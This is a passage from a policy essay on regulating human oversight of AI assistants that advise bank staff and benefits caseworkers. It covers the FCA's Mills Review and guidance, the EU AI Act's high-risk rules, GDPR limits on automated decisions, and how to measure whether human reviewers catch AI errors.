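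That ranking is a poor guide to the risk of a live assistant because it reflects how much the AI may do without permission, not how much the adviser depends on it. The Los Angeles caseworkers were free to reject every suggestion, yet they usually answered wrongly after seeing a wrong one. The review mentions "appropriate reliance" as a concern at the lowest level, but lists "over-reliance or weak challenge" only at the next two levels.

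Elsewhere, Mills is more careful about human review, calling oversight "not a simple safeguard" and warning that it weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack information or trust the AI too readily. It adds that having a person "in the loop" won't be enough, and that firms will have to specify what that person should do, what information she gets, when she can intervene, and how she records a challenge or escalates a problem. If the saver's bank had worked this out beforehand, it might have noticed that its advisers had only ten seconds to read a quotation.

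The Mills Review led to guidance but no AI rulebook. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA's board decides which of the review's seven recommendations to adopt. One is to clarify how accountability and consumer protection rules apply as AI becomes more autonomous. Kirk, Toms and colleagues advise firms to map how much autonomy their AI systems already have (*FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, 2026).

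On 19 October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which it updated on 1 December. Its examples of good and poor practice help firms apply the existing framework, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). In late November, the FCA added its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). These expectations matter more for supervised agents than for live assistants.

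### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. The design must also help these people stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

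These duties cover only high-risk systems because the Act sets stricter requirements for AI that could do more harm to people's health, safety or rights. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent safety assessment, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. Two assistants in the same benefits office can therefore be classified differently.

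| What the AI does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Explains benefit rules to a charity's adviser | Probably not | It doesn't assess claims for a public authority |
| Assesses claimants' eligibility for a benefits agency | Probably | The list includes eligibility for essential public benefits |
| Tells bank staff the terms of a savings account | Probably not | The list doesn't include general product information |
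| Assesses whether a loan applicant is creditworthy | Probably | The list includes creditworthiness |
| Suggests diagnoses to clinic staff | Often | Many such tools are medical devices that need independent assessment |
| Scores call-centre staff on their performance | Probably | The list includes evaluating workers |

Under the last row, software that scores an adviser on her calls could be high-risk, but the live assistant she uses on those calls is not, even when it gives her wrong answers.

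The Act makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work. A tool that summarises a claimant's phone call for a caseworker might qualify. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, which includes using personal data to assess their economic situation or health. A tool that works out eligibility from a claimant's income would therefore probably remain high-risk.

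None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A benefits agency that introduces an eligibility tool today therefore has about a year before Article 14 can apply to it.

Even then, helping staff stay aware of automation bias may not achieve much. The physicians in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output critically, but its errors still lowered their scores. The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For an eligibility tool, a check by one adviser can be enough.

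### When a person's part in a decision is meaningful

An eligibility decision may also come under data protection law, which already applies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it restrict decisions that both rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect on somebody.

The first condition still applies if an employee only presses a button. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's councils, explains that the person's involvement must be meaningful and more than "a token gesture". That person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In a recent case, an Austrian court gave weight to safeguards including training advisers to make their own assessment, routinely checking results, keeping records, discussing outcomes with the people concerned and offering an independent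 review.

In the SCHUFA case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it when deciding on loans. By that reasoning, if caseworkers almost always follow an AI tool's assessment of eligibility, the assessment may count as the decision even though a caseworker signs the letter.

Most advice falls outside these rules because it involves no decision. The adviser who told the saver that early withdrawals were free did not change the account's terms, and a general question about those terms may not involve personal data. Allocating welfare benefits or housing, by contrast, has a legal effect. If an AI tool advises a council to refuse a tenant's housing application, and an officer reads the file and is free to disagree, a person has made the decision. But if she approves 200 of the tool's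 recommendations in a seven-hour day, she has about two minutes for each, and a court might well call her involvement a token gesture.

Wrong advice can do as much harm as a wrong decision. If an adviser wrongly tells a tenant that he doesn't qualify for housing, he may never apply and end up without it, just as if the council had refused him. But he has no decision to contest, so these safeguards don't help him.

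The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives many organisations less reason to involve a person before a decision is made. Previously, organisations could fully automate significant decisions about people only in limited cases, such as with consent or where a contract required it. The Act keeps those limits only for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. The law firm Shoosmiths expected the change to take effect in early 2026. A council could then automate a decision based on a tenant's rent and income, but would still face the stricter limits if the decision used details of his disability.

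People keep the right to contest an automated decision and have a human review it. But a review after the decision usually happens only if the person affected asks for one, whereas a review beforehand can catch an error that they haven't noticed.

### Whether anyone has to measure the reviewers

None of these rules expressly requires a firm to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. The HKMA tells banks to validate the model, and FINRA suggests checking its outputs. Either check could show that a live assistant is wrong 5% of the time, but not whether advisers correct most of those errors or read them out to customers. Data protection law requires a competent reviewer with the authority to disagree. A reviewer could meet that standard and still miss most errors, as experienced caseworkers did in Los Angeles.

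The Consumer Duty comes closest to requiring a test of whether reviewers catch errors, because firms must monitor the outcomes their customers get. A bank could check a sample of recorded calls against the account terms and count the wrong answers. This would measure what matters most to customers, though it might not show how many errors the advisers had caught. An advocate of the Duty could fairly argue that if customers rarely get wrong answers, reviewers don't need a separate test.

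However, the Duty doesn't require the bank to use this measure. The bank could instead look at satisfaction scores and complaints, which miss many wrong answers. Even an accurate count of wrong answers wouldn't show whether to credit the tool or the advisers for the right ones. The bank needs to know this before it lets a chatbot answer customers directly or replaces the tool with one that makes different mistakes.

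SCHUFA also gives public agencies a legal reason to record how often staff overrule their AI. But like an edit rate, that record is of little use unless the agency knows which suggestions were wrong. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that oversight works before relying on it. This would address the problem, but none of these rules requires it.

### Principles or detailed rules

Regulators defend general principles mainly by pointing to how fast AI is changing. Mills notes that developers released more than 20 leading AI models between the start of work on the review in late 2025 and its publication. A rule written for one kind of system could soon be out of date. When the review came out, the FCA said its principles-based approach had been critical to keeping up. According to DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026), FCA director Charlotte Clark made a similar case to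 members of Parliament in June, saying the FCA focuses on outcomes and accountability instead of creating rules specifically for AI.

Critics say firms and customers can't tell what the principles require. In its response to the Mills Review's consultation, Citizens Advice asked the FCA to set out what the Consumer Duty means for AI. It also wanted clear rules on where firms need particular standards or processes, for example in advice, and where they shouldn't use AI at all. Mills reports that respondents "did not seek changes to this system" and wanted clarity about existing rules. That describes only part of Citizens Advice's response, which also called for mandatory labels on AI products and supported a new legal right to an explanation.

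BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that the FCA's October guidance "shines little light on regulatory expectations". Senior managers need to know before something goes wrong what counts as reasonable steps. If the FCA explains this only by punishing a manager afterwards, other firms learn from the case, but the customers have already lost money.

Generative AI is changing quickly, which is a good reason not to prescribe how a live assistant displays its sources, since a better design may appear next year. It is a weaker reason not to require measurement, because error pass-through means the same thing for a 2023 model as for a 2026 one. A new model also makes a fresh measurement more useful.

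A better objection is the amount of work involved. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, a firm has to examine about 2,000 to find 100 errors, and its estimate of pass-through could still be out by ten percentage points either way. With a better tool that is wrong 1% of the time, it has to examine about 10,000. A large bank could manage this, but a small debt advice charity might not ask its tool that many questions in a year. Planting errors in practice cases would take less work, but a firm could plant obvious ones to get a good score unless the regulator or an independent body chose them. Small organisations using the same tool could also pool their results, but an average might hide an office where advisers are too rushed to check.
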